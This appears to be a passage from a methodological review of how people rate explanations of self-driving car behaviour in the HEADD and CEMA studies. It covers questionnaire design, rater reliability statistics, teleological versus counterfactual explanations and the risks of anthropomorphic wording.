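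### Three quality questions or one?

The pairwise correlations between the scores for satisfaction, completeness and sufficient detail were all above 0.8. Gyevnar and colleagues averaged the three into a single quality score, which they used for their main results, and kept the trust question separate.

A correlation of 0.8 means that one score accounts for about 64% of the variation in the other. The simplest interpretation is that raters formed one overall opinion of each explanation and reported it three times. The three statements begin with the same eleven words, which would encourage this. Alternatively, some raters may give higher scores than others on everything. This alone would make the scores correlate across the whole dataset, even if each rater distinguished carefully between detail and completeness. Raters may also have been able to tell the qualities apart but seldom needed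 to, because most short explanations that lack detail are also incomplete, and people find them unsatisfying for both reasons.

An evaluator can check whether raters distinguish detail from completeness by including a few test explanations. If a car stops for pedestrians, "It stopped for the people crossing" is fairly complete but has little detail. Another text could give the car's speed, indicator and position before the corner in plenty of detail but never mention the pedestrians, which leaves out why the car stopped. If raters give each text matching scores for detail and completeness, they aren't distinguishing the two. Subtracting each rater's average before computing the correlations between ratings would show how much of the correlation comes from some raters scoring more generously than others.

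Averaging the three answers was a sensible way to get an overall score, since the average has less random noise than a single answer. But a machine can have a high average even if its explanations are incomplete.

The high correlations also invite a mistake about reliability. Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the items of a questionnaire go together. For $k$ items with an average correlation of $\bar r$, its standardised form is

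$$\alpha_{\text{Cronbach}} = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}.$$

Cronbach's alpha measures how consistent the items are with each other, so it can be high even when raters disagree. Three items that correlate at 0.8 give an alpha of 0.92, which looks excellent. If one rater scores an explanation 5, 5, 5 and another scores it 1, 1, 1, the items are perfectly consistent although the raters disagree completely.

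In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), participants filled in a questionnaire with separate parts for trust and distrust, whose Cronbach's alphas were 0.73 and 0.68. The two parts correlated at −0.6, rather than the −1 of exact opposites, partly because of measurement noise. Dividing by the square root of the product of the two alphas, the usual correction for unreliable scales, gives about −0.85. That is a strong relationship, but it leaves some room for people who neither trust nor distrust a system.

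### The four-item scheme used for CEMA

Gyevnar and colleagues used a shorter scheme when they needed good human explanations to compare with CEMA's. It had four items.

- Overall quality, from 1 to 5, covering relevance to the scene, correct language and clarity.
- Complexity, from 1 to 5, covering length and the number of causal relationships.
- Type, which could be teleological, mechanistic, descriptive or a combination.
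- Whether the explanation is contrastive.

They applied it to 382 explanations of four scenes (coincidentally also the number of HEADD's raters). It isn't entirely clear who judged them. In the main text they attribute the judging to a separate set of participants, but in the appendix they write "We annotated all remaining 382 explanations". They also don't state how many people judged each explanation.

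Four items are quick and probably adequate for sorting a few hundred texts. But the quality item is hard to interpret as a measure because it combines relevance, clarity and grammar, which can vary independently. An explanation in broken English may be relevant and clear. One rater will give it a 4 for its relevance and another a 2 for its grammar, and nobody can tell afterwards why the scores differ. The complexity item has the same fault because it combines length with the number of causes, and a long sentence can contain only one cause.

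HEADD measures complexity better by having raters count the causes while software counts the words and sentences and measures the distance between grammatically linked words. People count words slowly and inconsistently, so there is no reason to ask raters to do it.

One advantage of the type item over HEADD's scales is that it produces a category without a cut-off, but it doesn't record how much of each mode an explanation contains. For example, a paragraph about a braking car that ends with "to save time" is recorded only as a combination.

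### A questionnaire made for users

HEADD's four quality questions closely follow items in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a questionnaire that many studies of explainable AI have adapted. In *Measures for explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) treat satisfaction as one of six things to measure. The other five are the quality of an explanation before anyone uses it, the user's understanding, the user's curiosity, whether trust and reliance are appropriate, and how well the user and system perform together.

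*Features of Explainability* (2022), a study of counterfactual and causal explanations, contains a version of all eight items with wording for an app.

| The explanation... | In HEADD? |
|---|---|
| makes the reader understand how the app works | No |
| is satisfying | Yes |
| has sufficient detail | Yes |
| seems complete | Yes |
| tells the reader how to use the app | No |
| is useful to the reader's goals | No |
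| shows how accurate the app is | No |
| lets the reader judge when to trust the app | Yes |

Some of the omissions make sense. For example, people watching a clip of a junction don't need instructions for operating the blue car. But Gyevnar and colleagues also dropped usefulness to the reader's goals, which was the item closest to practical value, and the first item, which covered the reader's own sense of having understood.

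The HEADD questions also differ from the original items in subject. The original items concern an explanation of how a system works, while HEADD's concern "why the self-driving car behaved as it did" on one occasion. A person can be satisfied with the reason for a single lane change without understanding how the car makes decisions in general.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), an earlier version of the work, defines satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system. It distinguishes this from goodness, which independent judges, who should not have built the system, assess with a checklist and without any context of use. HEADD's raters were somewhere between users and independent judges. They answered questions meant for users without using a system, and they judged 13 explanations in a row, whereas a passenger would probably hear one.

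The validity of the scale was still unsettled in 2018. Its designers later examined content validity (whether the items cover the idea of satisfaction) and discriminant validity (whether the scale separates satisfaction from other things). Neither would show that satisfied people have understood the system correctly. Validity also doesn't automatically carry over from the full eight items to four reworded ones, so a team that shortens or rewords the scale should check it again. Even small changes in wording may matter. In *Features of Explainability*, the first item is about whether people "understand" how the app works, but in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* it is about whether they "know" how the machine learner works.

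Other questionnaires try to link opinion with behaviour. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Evaluating the Objective and Subjective Impacts of xAI* (2022) introduces one for people who work with an automated agent. One of its dimensions, simulatability, is roughly how well people feel they can follow the agent's reasoning for themselves, and has a reliability coefficient of 0.81. The combined score correlated with measures of trust, performance and how socially competent people found the agent, although the designers leave it to future studies to test whether this result holds. HEADD and CEMA lack comparable evidence for their quality scores.

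### None of the schemes covers correctness

HEADD's raters answered eleven questions, and none was about whether the explanation was true. The satisfaction scale has no such question either. For CEMA, Gyevnar and colleagues removed empty or obviously wrong responses before annotation, but a less obviously wrong explanation could still get full marks for relevance, language and clarity.

In HEADD's crossing scene, for example, the blue car slows before its right turn because a building blocks its view, according to Gyevnar and colleagues, who designed the scene. In one explanation, the car stopped for the pedestrians and also had to slow because "The right turn was also 90 degrees". This explanation scored 4.78 out of 5. It isn't plainly false, since a car does have to slow for a right-angle turn. But it leaves out the blocked view, which was the designers' intended reason, and no question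 let raters record that omission.

Raters who see only the clip would answer "Is this explanation correct?" by judging how plausible the explanation seems, so adding that question wouldn't help much. A better item would cover only visible events ("Everything this explanation says happened in the clip did happen") and offer "can't tell" as an answer. The evaluator would then have to establish the causes of the behaviour by other means.

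The schemes also have smaller gaps. HEADD has no question about clarity, so a muddled explanation and a clear but thin one can get the same score. CEMA's scheme leaves out trust and completeness. The satisfaction scale has no questions about content, so a team using it alone can learn that people preferred one explanation but not what was in it.

### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater reliability is how far independent raters give the same explanation the same score. Two measures suit ratings like these.

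Krippendorff's alpha, which has nothing to do with Cronbach's, compares two kinds of disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

When the ratings are numbers, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same explanation, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the whole set. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when two ratings of the same explanation differ as much as any two ratings taken at random. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and has versions for categories and for ordered scales whose steps may be unequal.

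Suppose three raters give one explanation 4, 4 and 5, and another 2, 2 and 3. Then $D_o$ is 0.67, $D_e$ is 2.93 and alpha is 0.77. If the second explanation is instead as good as the first and also gets 4, 4 and 5, the raters still differ by no more than a point, so $D_o$ stays at 0.67, but $D_e$ falls to 0.53 and alpha drops to −0.25. A low alpha can therefore mean that raters disagree or that the explanations hardly differ in quality, and readers need to see the spread of the scores to know which.

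The intraclass correlation, or ICC, starts from a model of where a score comes from. The score that rater $j$ gives explanation $i$ is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + e_i + r_j + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $e_i$ is how much better or worse than average the explanation is, $r_j$ is how generous the rater is, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else. The ICC is the share of the total variance that comes from the explanations:

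$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

If raters only need to put explanations in the same order, the evaluator can leave out $\sigma_r^2$, since a uniformly strict rater still ranks them correctly. Studies should state whether they include this term.

HEADD's design rules out the simpler approach of comparing raters in pairs. Each scene has about 70 explanations, and each rater judged 13 randomly chosen ones, so two raters of the same scene have only two or three explanations in common on average.

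Gyevnar and colleagues report neither alpha nor the ICC for HEADD. They do report a power analysis, but it estimates the chance of detecting an effect of a certain size, not how well raters agree. It also assumes 103 non-descriptive explanations per scene, which is about the total number of responses per scene before cleaning, including descriptive ones.

The missing ICC should be easy to compute. Gyevnar and colleagues analysed the ratings with mixed-effects models that allow for differences between scenes, explanations and raters, and such models estimate the variances that the ICC requires. They have also published their data and analysis code. The data must include each rater's individual scores, because the code could not fit these models without them. An evaluator could fit the same kind of model without predictors and use the variances for explanations and raters to compute an ICC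 in a few minutes.

For CEMA, a rough estimate is possible from published summaries. In the user study, raters judged on a scale from 1 to 5 how well each statement explained the car's actions, and Gyevnar and colleagues list the mean and standard deviation for every explanation. In the lane-change scene, 27 of the explanations had between 23 and 28 ratings each. The average variance of the ratings within an explanation is 1.23, and the variance of the 27 means is 0.23. Some of the variation between the means is luck, about 1.23/26 or 0.05, which leaves 0.18 for real differences between explanations. The reliability of a single rating is therefore

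$$\frac{0.18}{0.18+1.23} \approx 0.13.$$

The same calculation gives about 0.12 and 0.13 for two of the other scenes and 0.08 for the remaining one. These values are low, so one person's opinion of an explanation barely predicts another's.

HEADD probably has a higher ICC than CEMA, because it includes poor explanations as well as good ones and its quality score averages three answers. The CEMA team had selected its human explanations for high quality, which narrows the range and lowers the ICC, as in the invented example with two equally good explanations. These differences are a reason to compute HEADD's ICC, but they don't establish that it is higher.

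### How many raters an explanation needs

Suppose that ratings of an explanation have a standard deviation of 1.2, close to that of the CEMA ratings. The standard error of the mean of $m$ independent ratings is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{m}$. With five raters it is $1.2/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.54$, and with 26 it is $1.2/\sqrt{26} \approx 0.24$. If the evaluator estimates the standard deviation from the same ratings, a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.5 points on either side of the mean with five raters and about half a point with 26.

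On a scale from 1 to 5, an interval of 1.5 points either way covers three quarters of the range. In HEADD's crossing scene, one explanation has a quality score of 3.33 and another 3.4. With only five to seven raters each, this difference is too small to show that raters prefer the second.

The other example concerns reliability. Averaging several raters cancels some of their individual quirks, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the effect. If one rater has reliability $\rho$, the mean of $m$ raters has reliability

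$$R_m = \frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If a single rating has reliability $\rho = 0.25$, the average of five raters' scores has reliability $1.25/2 \approx 0.63$, and reaching 0.8, a common target, takes twelve raters. The number of raters needed depends heavily on $\rho$.

| Reliability of one rater | Mean of 5 raters | Mean of 12 | Mean of 26 | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 36 |
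| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 12 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 4 |

A team should therefore run a pilot with perhaps 20 explanations and ten raters for each, then estimate the ICC before deciding how many people to recruit. The pilot estimate will be imprecise, so the team should plan for a somewhat lower value.

Unreliable scores do the most harm when a team uses them to pick the best explanations, since some will rank at the top because their raters were lenient. With a reliability of 0.63, an explanation that scores one point above average is best estimated to be only about 0.63 points above it. A second group of raters would tend to score it lower. If that group rates the selected explanations alongside machine-written ones, the team should use only the second group's scores for both.

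Comparing whole sets of explanations calls for a different use of the budget. Suppose the evaluator wants the average quality of everything that a system writes, and treats the explanations in the study as a sample of it. With $n$ explanations and $m$ different raters for each, the variance of that average is

$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm},$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of ratings within an explanation. Take $\sigma_w = 1.2$ and $\rho = 0.25$ again, so that $\sigma_e^2$ is 0.48, and suppose there is money for 500 ratings. Spending them on 100 explanations with five raters each gives a standard error of 0.09. Spending them on 20 explanations with 25 raters each gives 0.16. So five raters per explanation, as in HEADD, is a reasonable number for comparing large groups of explanations and a poor one for ranking individual texts.

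All these formulas assume that raters judge independently and are interchangeable, so that differences between their ratings are noise around a common value. This may not hold when raters want different things from an explanation.

### When disagreement isn't error

When raters disagree on a content question, such as whether a sentence contains one cause or two, usually the instructions are unclear, the sentence is ambiguous, or some raters weren't paying attention. The team can look at the sentence and improve the instructions. For a yes-or-no item, such as HEADD's question about contrastive explanations, the team can also take the majority answer fairly safely.

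For quality questions, an average can hide disagreement among raters. In Gyevnar and colleagues' summary of CEMA ratings for the merging scene, one explanation had a mean of 3.07 from 27 raters, but the quartiles imply that at least eight people gave it a 1 and seven gave it a 5. Another explanation of that scene had almost the same mean, 3.15, with the middle half of its ratings between 2 and 4. Reporting only the averages would make the two look equally mediocre, although over half the raters gave the first one the lowest or highest possible mark.

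Adding raters would make the average more precise but would not resolve such a split. Even if the average is 3, very few people may think the explanation deserves that score.

Asking the same people to rate the same explanations again can separate noise from real differences between raters. If a rater gives an explanation a 5 on Monday and a 2 on Thursday, the first score was unreliable. If raters repeat their own scores but still differ from one another, they judge the explanations differently. In the ICC model, both kinds of disagreement end up in $\varepsilon_{ij}$, and only repeated ratings can separate them. Raters may remember their first answers, which would make them look more consistent than they are, so the repeats should come after a gap and be mixed in with other explanations.

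The team can also ask raters why they would want an explanation. HEADD's raters answered this question before they read any explanations. Their options included checking that they had understood the car correctly, learning what it would do next, and learning why it hadn't done something else. Gyevnar and colleagues did not analyse the answers but included them in the dataset, so an evaluator could compare the quality scores of raters who wanted to know the car's next move with those of raters who wanted to know why it hadn't done something else. Raters could choose several reasons, so the groups would overlap, and with five to seven raters per explanation, the comparison would have to pool many explanations. If the groups preferred different explanations, a system serving both would need to find out what each person wanted to know before answering, and a single quality score would be the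 wrong target for optimisation.

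## What raters reward

The HEADD explanations that scored best tended to be long, name several causes and refer to what the blue car was trying to do. Answers to the counterfactual prompt scored worst on average. The difference between prompts is experimental evidence, because the researchers assigned the prompts. The link between goals and high scores is only a correlation, since it rests on the raters' own judgments of how much each explanation had to do with goals.

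### The effect of the prompt

Gyevnar and colleagues compared the prompts with a mixed-effects model, which is a kind of regression. Slightly simplified, it is

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_M M_i + \beta_T T_i + s_i + e_i + r_j + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the quality score that rater $j$ gives explanation $i$. $M_i$ is 1 if the explanation answers the mechanistic prompt and 0 otherwise, and $T_i$ is 1 if it answers the teleological prompt and 0 otherwise. Both are 0 for counterfactual explanations, so each $\beta$ compares a prompt with the counterfactual prompt. The terms $s_i$, $e_i$ and $r_j$ stand for the scene, the explanation and the rater's generosity.

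| Compared with the counterfactual prompt | Effect on quality (95% interval) | Effect on trust (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic prompt | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.14) | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.08) |
| Teleological prompt | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09) |

Both prompts produced better-rated explanations than the counterfactual prompt did, but the differences are small. Their size depends on the units of the coefficients, which the paper states only for a later model, where they are standardised. The coefficients here are probably standardised too, because ratings vary so much that such narrow intervals would otherwise be hard to explain. If so, since a yes-or-no variable that is 1 for a third of the explanations has a standard deviation of about 0.47, a coefficient of 0.10 means a difference of 0.10/0.47, or about a fifth of a standard deviation of the ratings. That is roughly a quarter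 of a point on the scale from 1 to 5.

The effect on trust (how much an explanation helps the rater judge when to trust the car) is weaker still, and for the teleological prompt the interval includes zero. There is also no sign that asking for a purpose worked better than asking what influenced the car. The prompt results alone therefore don't support citing HEADD as evidence that people prefer teleological explanations to mechanistic ones.

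Answers to the same prompt differed far more than the prompts did. Gyevnar and colleagues print three rated answers to each prompt for scene 8, in which the blue car turns right and then stops for pedestrians.

| Prompt | Reason or alternative given | Words in full answer | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleological | "to obey traffic laws and maintain the safety of the pedestrians crossing the street" | 20 | 4.80 |
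| Teleological | "the logical way to stay on the main road" | 11 | 3.33 |
| Teleological | "It just followed the directions" | 5 | 2.06 |
| Mechanistic | Two pedestrians waiting to cross, and a right-angle turn | 43 | 4.78 |
| Mechanistic | Road markings showing that the car had to turn right | 22 | 3.40 |
| Mechanistic | The zebra crossing, "a bit" | 9 | 2.00 |
| Counterfactual | With no pedestrians, the car could have sped up at once | 26 | 4.33 |
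| Counterfactual | Not waiting could have caused an accident | 22 | 3.00 |
| Counterfactual | The car could have kept going, "maybe hitting the people walking" | 12 | 2.13 |

Each prompt produced at least one good answer and one poor one. The two middling answers about staying on the road both give a purpose for the turn but don't explain the stop. Raters apparently give little credit for a purpose that explains the wrong part of the manoeuvre.

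The three counterfactual examples fit poorly with the theory behind the study. Gyevnar and colleagues expected people to be dissatisfied with counterfactuals that remove the cause, because these don't give a purpose, whereas counterfactuals that change the car's action do. Yet the best-rated example removes the pedestrians, while the other two change the action. Three examples can't settle whether the theory is right, but a researcher could sort the dataset's 300 or so answers to the counterfactual prompt by what they change and compare the scores.

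### Goals as the best predictor

Gyevnar and colleagues then focused on what raters found in the explanations rather than what explainers had been asked. Their model predicted quality from the raters' scores for three kinds of content (goals, other road users' actions, and road layout or traffic laws), along with the number of causes and the prompt. To find out which kind of content mattered most, they removed each of the three content scores in turn and measured how much worse the model's predictions became.

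The measure was the Akaike Information Criterion, or AIC:

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln \hat{L},$$

where $k$ is the number of quantities the model has to estimate and $\hat{L}$ is the likelihood of the observed ratings under the fitted model. A lower AIC is better. The first term penalises complexity, since adding predictors always makes a model fit at least a little better. A single AIC means nothing by itself, and only models of the same ratings can be compared.

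| Predictor removed | AIC for quality | AIC for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, desires or intentions (teleology) | 14262 | 14712 |
| Road layout or traffic laws | 14139 | 14633 |
| Other road users' actions | 14108 | 14577 |

Removing teleology worsened both models the most, so it is the best predictor of the three. All three versions of a model have the same $k$, so their AIC values differ only because of fit.

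An AIC gap of 123 is very strong evidence by the usual standards, but the effect per rating is small. Half the gap is the difference in log-likelihood, or about 0.012 for each of the 5,222 ratings. So a model that accounts for goals but not road layout makes each observed rating, on average, about 1.2% more probable than a model that accounts for road layout but not goals. The gap is large because this slight advantage adds up over thousands of ratings.

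The comparison also favours teleology because the researchers removed the two mechanistic scales only one at a time. Each time, the other scale and the number of causes stayed in the model and could make up for some of the loss. Teleology had only one scale, so removing it took away nearly all the model's information about goals. The table therefore supports the claim that teleology was the best single predictor, but not the claim that purposes matter more to raters than mechanistic causes taken together. Removing both mechanistic scales at once would test the second claim.

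Perceived teleology predicted quality even after controlling for the prompt, and Gyevnar and colleagues found no sign that its effect depended on the prompt. Mechanistic and counterfactual answers that mentioned the car's goals also tended to score higher. This suggests adding the goal to a causal explanation instead of choosing between the two. "It moved left because the car ahead was braking, and it wanted to keep its speed" would be a reasonable form to test.

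The results looked similar across the 14 scenes. Letting the effect of the prompt vary by scene slightly worsened the AIC, from 15060 to 15070, so there was no evidence that counterfactual answers did badly only in certain scenes. With about 70 explanations per scene, though, the study could have missed moderate differences.

### More causes and more words

Raters gave higher scores to longer explanations and to those that named more causes. Length helped answers to the mechanistic and teleological prompts more than it helped counterfactual answers. Counterfactual answers scored lowest even though they were the longest on average, so brevity doesn't explain their low scores. They still scored lower when Gyevnar and colleagues controlled for each of their measures of linguistic complexity.

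Longer explanations score higher partly because two of the three questions in the quality score concern detail and completeness, and a five-word explanation can hardly do well on detail. Length also reflects effort, since someone who writes 40 words has probably watched the clip more carefully than someone who writes nine.

Gyevnar and colleagues regard their result on the number of causes as a replication of earlier studies of everyday explanations, including a 2017 study by Zemla and colleagues. In that study, 235 people each read one of 24 explanations on topics including history, law, public health and social policy. The explanations came from a Reddit forum where users explain things in simple terms. An explanation's quality correlated at 0.64 with its number of separate root causes and at 0.60 with its number of words. Ratings of how well articulated it was predicted quality better,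 at 0.79, and once the analysis included them, length no longer reliably predicted quality. HEADD's raters did not rate clarity, so some of their apparent preference for longer texts may be a preference for better writing.

Zemla and colleagues followed this with an experiment. For each of six questions, they wrote two explanations with no causes in common and joined them to make a third. The joined version was rated higher than the average of its parts for all six questions, and 75 of the 90 participants gave the joined versions higher scores on average. But the joined versions were also about twice as long, so the experiment can't show whether participants preferred more causes or more text. The ratings also may not reflect accuracy. One explanation attributed China's population growth partly to a falling death rate, although the rate had risen slightly over the period. The researchers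 suggest that people who aren't asked whether a cause is real may assume that it is.

Lim (2018), in *Easy Explanations or Elaborate Elucidations?*, contrasts Zemla's results with Tania Lombrozo's earlier finding that people were more satisfied by explanations with fewer causes. To reconcile the two, he proposes complexity matching, the idea that people want an explanation about as complex as the thing it explains. The tasks also differed. Lombrozo's participants had to infer which causes were behind some observed effects, and each extra cause makes such an inference less likely to be right. Zemla's participants, like HEADD's raters, only had to rate a finished explanation.

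If complexity matching holds for driving, extra causes should help more in a scene like the lane change, where the other car's speed, position and intended turn all matter, than in one where a car slows for a bend. One hint of this in HEADD is that the effect of length varied a little between scenes. The AIC rose from 14900 to 14908 when the model ignored that variation. An evaluator who pools all 14 scenes could conclude that a system should always give longer explanations, when it may need them only for complicated scenes.

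The number of causes is also a poor target to optimise. In the enlarged lane-change scene with 20 vehicles, a program could list a dozen cars, most of which had no influence on the blue one. Raters who can't tell which cars mattered might well rate the list highly.

### What the HEADD results leave open

The problems below are criticisms of the design, not findings from the study.

The same people rated content and quality, so someone who liked an explanation may also have credited it with saying more about goals. The mixed-effects model corrects for raters who give high scores to everything, but not for a rater's favourable impression of one particular explanation. That impression would affect all the content scales, but perhaps not equally. Raters can check fairly easily whether an explanation mentions other road users, but judging how much it "targets" the car's goals, desires or intentions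 is more subjective, so part of teleology's lead could come from this effect.

The published data allow a better test. For each quality score from rater $j$, a researcher could replace that rater's own teleology score with the average from the other raters of the same explanation:

$$\bar{t}_{i,-j} = \frac{1}{m_i - 1}\sum_{l \neq j} t_{il},$$

where $t_{il}$ is the teleology score that rater $l$ gives explanation $i$, and $m_i$ is the number of raters. One person's passing impression can't affect other people's scores. If $\bar{t}_{i,-j}$ still predicts quality better than the corresponding averages for the other content scores, the finding is much stronger. The averages would rest on only four to six people and would be noisy, so some drop in the effect is to be expected in any case. Nor would the test remove an impression that everyone shares, such as admiration for a well-written sentence.

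The comparison between prompts avoids this problem but has another. Explainers who saw the counterfactual prompt had to describe changes to the scene that would make the car act differently, but raters judged each answer as an "explanation of why the self-driving car behaved as it did", which is a different question. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) draws on a long tradition in philosophy that treats explanations as answers to "why?" questions. People usually understand such a question against a set of alternatives that depends on the context and their interests, and this affects what counts as a good answer. For example, "The road could have been straight" is a good reply to somebody who wants a change to the sharp-bend scene, but it sounds evasive as an explanation of why the car slowed down.

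The counterfactual answers may therefore have scored lower because they answered a different question, not because people dislike counterfactual explanations. The mechanistic and teleological prompts began with "Explain", while the counterfactual prompt began with "Describe". A fairer study would ask everyone why the car acted as it did and have some of them phrase the answer as "if … had been different". The researchers also removed replies from people who couldn't think of any change, which probably raised the counterfactual scores a little, so the prompt's true disadvantage could be somewhat larger than reported.

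Gyevnar and colleagues found no difference in quality between explanations written by people who had read about a "car" and those written by people who had read about a "self-driving car" ($p = 0.44$), and no difference in perceived teleology ($p = 0.40$). The Bayes factor was 0.02 in both cases, which means that the ratings were about 50 times as likely under a model that ignores the label as under one that includes it. This is good evidence that there is no difference, which a high $p$-value alone would not provide.

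This shows that people write about both kinds of driver in much the same way. It is weak evidence about how raters treat human drivers, because all four quality questions refer to a "self-driving car", whichever label the explainer had seen. Gyevnar and colleagues go further and conclude that "there is no penalty for using teleology to explain the behavior of artificial agents". They are right in one sense, because explanations that used goal language tended to get higher ratings even though the quality questions described a machine. To find out whether raters would reward goal language more for a human driver, a study would also have to vary the label that raters see.

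In an earlier version of the paper, from March 2024, Gyevnar and colleagues also gave a random half of the explainers who read about a "self-driving car" a general account of how the vehicle works, to find out whether this would change their explanations. The 2025 paper no longer lists this condition among its variables, but in it they acknowledge that people might want other explanations if they knew more about the system driving the car.

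### When people preferred counterfactuals

HEADD's result conflicts with earlier findings about simple AI systems. Gyevnar and colleagues' main example is a set of 2023 experiments by Celar and Byrne about an app that decides whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applies a standard formula to the person's weight, gender, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether they have eaten.

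In the first experiment, 177 people each rated how helpful the explanations were for 16 of the app's decisions. Some read counterfactual explanations, for example that a man would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach. Others read causal ones, which would count as mechanistic in HEADD, for example that he was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach. People rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful. The same was true for participants who saw an invented app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle, so the preference didn't depend on knowing the subject.

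The preference was not clear in every experiment. In a second experiment, where participants had to make their own decisions, the ratings differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.068$). In two more, the app gave wrong decisions with wrong explanations, and participants showed no clear preference. The preferred explanations were also not always more useful. In the first experiment, participants predicted the app's decisions equally well with either kind of explanation.

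Gyevnar and colleagues attribute the conflict to the complexity of the system. An app that applies a formula is easy to think of as a rule, and a counterfactual shows directly how a different input would change its output. People are more likely to see a car manoeuvring among other cars as an agent. They then want to know what it is trying to do, which they can't learn by removing a cause from the scene.

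This account is plausible, and the strong result for perceived teleology fits it. But the studies differ in so many other ways that complexity may not be the reason.

- The app's explanations came in matched pairs that gave the same cause in different words. In HEADD, different prompts drew out different content as well as different wording.
- The app had only two possible decisions, so the alternative to "under the limit" was obvious. The blue car could have slowed down, stopped, turned or changed lanes, and a counterfactual has to make clear which of these it means.
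- Participants in the app experiments saw only one kind of explanation. HEADD's raters read a mixture of all three and could compare them.
- Those who used the app saw 16 cases of the same rule and knew from the start that they would later have to predict its decisions or make their own. HEADD's raters watched a single clip and had nothing to do afterwards except rate.

The last difference may be especially important. *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations* (Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) reports three studies in which people rated an explanation more highly when it supported the kind of inference their next task required, even when mechanistic, teleological and formal (category-based) explanations were all appropriate. Someone who expects to predict an app's next decision can use "if she had drunk less", because it shows which way the decision would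 change. A passenger wondering where the car is heading has more use for an explanation that gives the car's goal. On this view, the mode of explanation raters prefer depends on their task, and a study that gives them no task measures their preference for an unspecified situation.

A large study of everyday explanations by Sulik and colleagues also suggests that raters don't favour a single kind of explanation. People wrote and rated thousands of answers to "why?" questions from several domains, and either functional or mechanistic content best predicted satisfaction. Functional content is close to what HEADD calls teleological, so the result fits well with HEADD's comparison of prompts, in which the mechanistic and teleological ones did about equally well. However, the study's questions were about general facts, such as why thunder makes a noise, while HEADD's are about one car on one occasion.

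A direct test of the complexity account would show raters the HEADD clips with matched sentences: "The blue car changed lanes because the car ahead slowed down" and "If the car ahead had not slowed down, the blue car would not have changed lanes." If raters still prefer the first, the wording or the setting explains the difference. If the preference disappears, HEADD's original result came mostly from its prompts.

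### Explanations with little in them

If raters reward causes, length and good phrasing, an explanation might score well while giving them almost no information. Tešić and Hahn note that research has consistently found that people are more confident in a claim once they have an explanation for it. This can be reasonable, since a good explanation is evidence, but raters may also give some credit just because there is an explanation.

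HEADD's raters did discriminate between explanations. They gave "It just followed the directions", which explains almost nothing, an average of 2.06. But that answer is also very short, and a longer one could be just as empty: "The blue car assessed the situation at the junction and adjusted its speed and position so that it could continue its journey safely." This mentions a purpose, sounds competent and would fit nearly any of the 14 clips.

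Raters are probably worse at noticing that an explanation is empty when they don't know the subject, as the experiments with wrong explanations suggest. When the apps gave wrong decisions and reversed the reasons, people found the explanations less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals. Anyone can tell that drinking on an empty stomach doesn't keep a person under the limit, but few people know enough to dispute that a chemical was safe because it had a certain "PNEC rating". HEADD's raters knew about roads and pedestrians, which protected them to some extent, but an explanation that cites a planner's cost function or confidence score puts them in the same position as the people judging chemicals.

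An evaluator can guard against this with little effort by mixing a few placebo explanations in with the real ones. The placebos should be grammatical, about as long as the real explanations, and true of almost any scene. Their average score is the baseline for the comparison. If placebos average 3.2 and a system's explanations average 3.6, only 0.4 points come from what the explanations add about the scene. Comparing placebos with and without a stated purpose would also show how much of the reward for teleology comes from goal language alone.

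### The cost of talking about goals

Even if people prefer explanations in terms of goals, that may not be a sufficient reason to give them. Gyevnar and colleagues warn of two harms, which their study did not measure. A company could deliberately use such language to shift blame, and after an accident, an explanation that presents the car as a person making choices may draw attention away from the people who designed it.

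The other harm requires no bad intent. An explanation such as "The car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" encourages people to think of the vehicle as humanlike, which biases them in ways that are hard to predict. For example, a passenger might assume that the car will recognise a pedestrian in a wheelchair or a bulky costume, as a person who wanted to avoid pedestrians would, but the car may not.

HEADD's teleology scale combines goals, desires and intentions in one score, although some of this language suggests a mind more than the rest. "It slowed down to let the pedestrians cross" gives a purpose without much suggestion of a mind, while "it wanted to be considerate" suggests one more strongly. We therefore can't tell from the published results whether raters reward the purpose or the humanlike wording. An evaluator could have people rate a plain and a humanlike version of the same explanation,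 then show them a clip in which the car hits someone and ask how responsible the manufacturer is. If the plain version is equally satisfying and leaves more of the responsibility with the manufacturer, there would be little reason to use the humanlike one.

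## Comparing machine explanations with the human baseline

HEADD's raters judged only explanations that people had written. To compare machine explanations with human ones, the same raters have to judge both, and Gyevnar and colleagues did this for CEMA. When nothing marked CEMA's explanations as the car's own, they scored about the same as the human ones, and the results don't rule out that CEMA's are rated slightly lower. That is weaker than the paper's conclusion that people rate CEMA's explanations at least as highly as good human ones.

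### Choosing the human explanations

The human explanations covered four scenes: the lane change, a turn at a junction, an entry to a roundabout and a turn into a road with a queue of cars. The 54 explainers gave 408 answers, and Gyevnar and colleagues removed 26 as unusable. They scored the remaining 382 with their four-item scheme, then chose about a quarter of them, 25 for each scene.

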